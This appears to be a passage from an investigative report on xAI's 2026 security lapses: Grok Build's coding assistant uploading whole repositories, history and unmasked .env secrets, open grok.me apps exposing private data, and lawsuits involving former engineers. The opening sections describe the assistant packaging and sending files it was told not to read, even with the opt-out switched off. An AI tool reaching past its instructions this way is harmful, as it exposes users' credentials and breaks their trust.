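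Any assistant that relies on a remote model has to send it the parts of the code it is working on, but Grok Build sent much more. In one test, cereblab told it to reply "OK" and not to read any files. The program still packaged the entire repository, including its history, and uploaded it to storage that xAI rented from Google. The researcher opened the captured package and recovered a marked file that the assistant had not been asked to read.

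In a second test, with a 12-gigabyte repository of random files, Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes before the transfer broke off. That was about 27,800 times the 192 kilobytes needed for the conversation with the model.

The history is especially sensitive because it keeps keys that programmers have since deleted from the code. Grok Build also sent the contents of any .env settings file it read, without masking the secrets. The xAI employee's key had leaked from such a file the year before.

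A setting called "Improve the model" looked like an opt-out, but uploads remained enabled after cereblab switched it off. According to TNW, xAI had advertised the tool by claiming "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session". The tests show that this was false for the version cereblab examined. In passages Gergely quotes in *The Pulse*, the researcher notes that the tests don't show that xAI trained models on the code.

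xAI reacted quickly once the analysis was public. It turned the uploads off from its own servers, so users didn't have to install anything. On Monday, July 13, Musk promised that all the data uploaded so far would be "completely and utterly deleted", according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information*. On July 15 the company published the program's source code. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, found remnants of the upload code there, but the function for uploading a session now simply returned an error.

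xAI's explanation was less convincing. The company said it had retained data by default during an early test phase, had respected users' choice to disable uploads, and had not retained data from customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. The claim about disabling uploads is consistent with cereblab's test if a setting other than "Improve the model" controlled them. Gergely describes a privacy command that users had not been told about. If that was the setting, xAI respected a choice that most people didn't know they had. Gergely also argues that a project's history and secret files are useless for debugging, which was Musk's stated reason for keeping data.

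Deletion doesn't fully repair the damage, because customers whose keys were in the upload can't know who saw them. The safe course is to replace every key. TNW reports that no independent auditor has confirmed the deletion. Axios reports that other details remain unclear, including how many users were affected, how long xAI stored the data and whether anyone looked at it.

The episode is mixed evidence that xAI had improved. The company stopped the uploads remotely soon after publication, a much better response than in July 2025, when it left @grok running for most of a day. But the company had designed a feature that collected customers' secrets, any review it went through had not stopped it, and an outsider again found the problem first.

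### November 2026: open apps

xAI launched a separate app builder on July 28, 2026, also as part of Grok Build. A user describes an app in ordinary language, and Grok writes it and can publish it at an address ending in grok.me.

In November the security firm Claroc looked for these apps and found 43,601 addresses, of which it tried 43,551. Of the 37,571 apps still online, 35,578, or 94.7%, opened without a login. Le Monde Informatique's *Grok Build* (2026) also reports the same counts. The summary of 凤凰网's *马斯克自家AI暴露自家机密？* (2026), a Chinese news report, mistakenly applies the percentage to all the addresses Claroc tried. The correct share of those is about 82%.

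Most of the 35,578 open apps were games, calculators and advertising pages that their creators probably wanted people to see, so the total exaggerates the problem. Claroc estimated that about one in ten of the open apps contained sensitive or internal information, and that 650 to 800 held private data. *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) lists some of the worst exposures: a roster of more than 3,500 hospital employees, a clinical briefing on an intensive care patient, and a timesheet app with 18 readable passwords in its code.

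Employees of xAI (by then called SpaceXSI) and X had made 24 of the open apps. According to Cornelißen's *Grok Build* (2026), these included a new salesperson's training plan containing the addresses of internal systems, a sales map with 594 customer accounts, and a confidential advertising proposal from X to a US federal agency. Any of them published on the day the app builder launched could have been open for about 15 weeks.

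The apps were easy to find through records of address lookups. Each app has its own name under grok.me, which a browser has to look up in the internet's directory system. Some companies collect records of these lookups and let others search them, so strangers can find an address made of random words even if its owner sent it to only two colleagues.

When a user publishes an app, Grok offers three settings: "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" and "Only you". In the paid account Claroc used, "Anyone with the link" was already selected. xAI replied that apps stay private until their creators choose to share them, that publishing takes several steps, and that its employees' accounts start with "Only you" selected.

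Both accounts can be accurate, since a user can click through several steps without changing a setting. If they are, xAI gave its own employees a safer default than it gave at least one paying customer. The reply doesn't explain the 24 staff apps. The employees may have used ordinary accounts or published before the safer default existed. They may also have chosen the open setting themselves, perhaps to send a colleague a convenient link, which a safer default can't prevent.

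Restricting who can open the page might not have been enough either. Claroc had Grok build a test app with a Google login for a four-person sales team. Anyone who logged in with a Google account could read, change and delete the customer records, because the app didn't check whether they belonged to the team.

Claroc contacted xAI on November 8, reported another 22 staff apps the next day and published its findings on November 10. xAI took down all 24. As of November 12, no one had publicly confirmed that xAI had changed the default for customers or secured the other apps.

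xAI had recently had a public warning. On October 22, David Singleton, who works on another AI product called Muse, announced that strangers could discover some of its shared pages through the same kind of lookup records, and that Muse had disabled sharing immediately. xAI had more than two weeks before Claroc's first message to check whether its own links had the same weakness. It also had an easier way to find the staff apps than Claroc did, because it ran the service and could presumably see which accounts had published them.

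### How these exposures differ from a leaked key

xAI could stop the misuse of a leaked key by cancelling it. In both Grok Build cases, the product itself moved or displayed customers' information as its settings told it to, so there was no single credential to cancel. xAI had to change the product, and the customers had to deal with whatever had already escaped.

The exposures also differed in who could access the data. Grok Build's coding assistant sent files to xAI's private storage, and nobody has reported that outsiders got in. Anyone on the internet could use the open apps. The uploads were therefore a breach of trust by a supplier, while the open apps are closer to the 2025 leaks, particularly the 24 that xAI and X employees had published.

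Unsafe defaults can also affect far more people than one employee's mistake. If 5% of 40,000 users overlook a setting, 2,000 apps are left open. A company can reduce that number by changing the default once, but training its own staff better would not help those customers.

The two kinds of failure can still lead to each other. Every working key in an uploaded repository, and every password in an open app, is a leaked credential that its owner may have to revoke. The 2026 exposures show that xAI was still releasing products without enough attention to the secrets users put into them, but they don't show whether it now handles its own keys better.

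### The lawsuits by and against former engineers

Two lawsuits make claims about xAI's internal controls. Both sets of claims are allegations.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in a California state court in June 2026. He claims that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about Grok's safety, discriminatory bias and other risks, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. *Ex-Ingenieur reicht Klage ein* (2026) reports that Kim joined in 2024 as one of xAI's early employees and says the company blocked his efforts to make Grok safer. Both reports cover the filing of the suit and include no court findings.

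xAI's framework lists warnings from employees among the ways it learns of serious incidents. If Kim's account is right, that channel was unsafe for the person using it, and other engineers would have had good reason to keep quiet about a bad prompt or a careless release. A dismissed employee also has an interest in linking the dismissal to safety, and xAI may have had other reasons for it. The reported claims don't tie his warnings to any of the 2025 incidents.

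In the other case, xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, in a federal court in California in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential information about Grok before leaving for a job at OpenAI. If that is true, an insider was able to take company files, which could do more lasting harm than a leaked key because xAI can cancel a key but not a copied file. The complaint needs careful reading as evidence about security because a company that sues over trade secrets has to show that it took reasonable steps to protect them. xAI therefore had a reason to describe its controls favorably and to blame the loss on one person's dishonesty.
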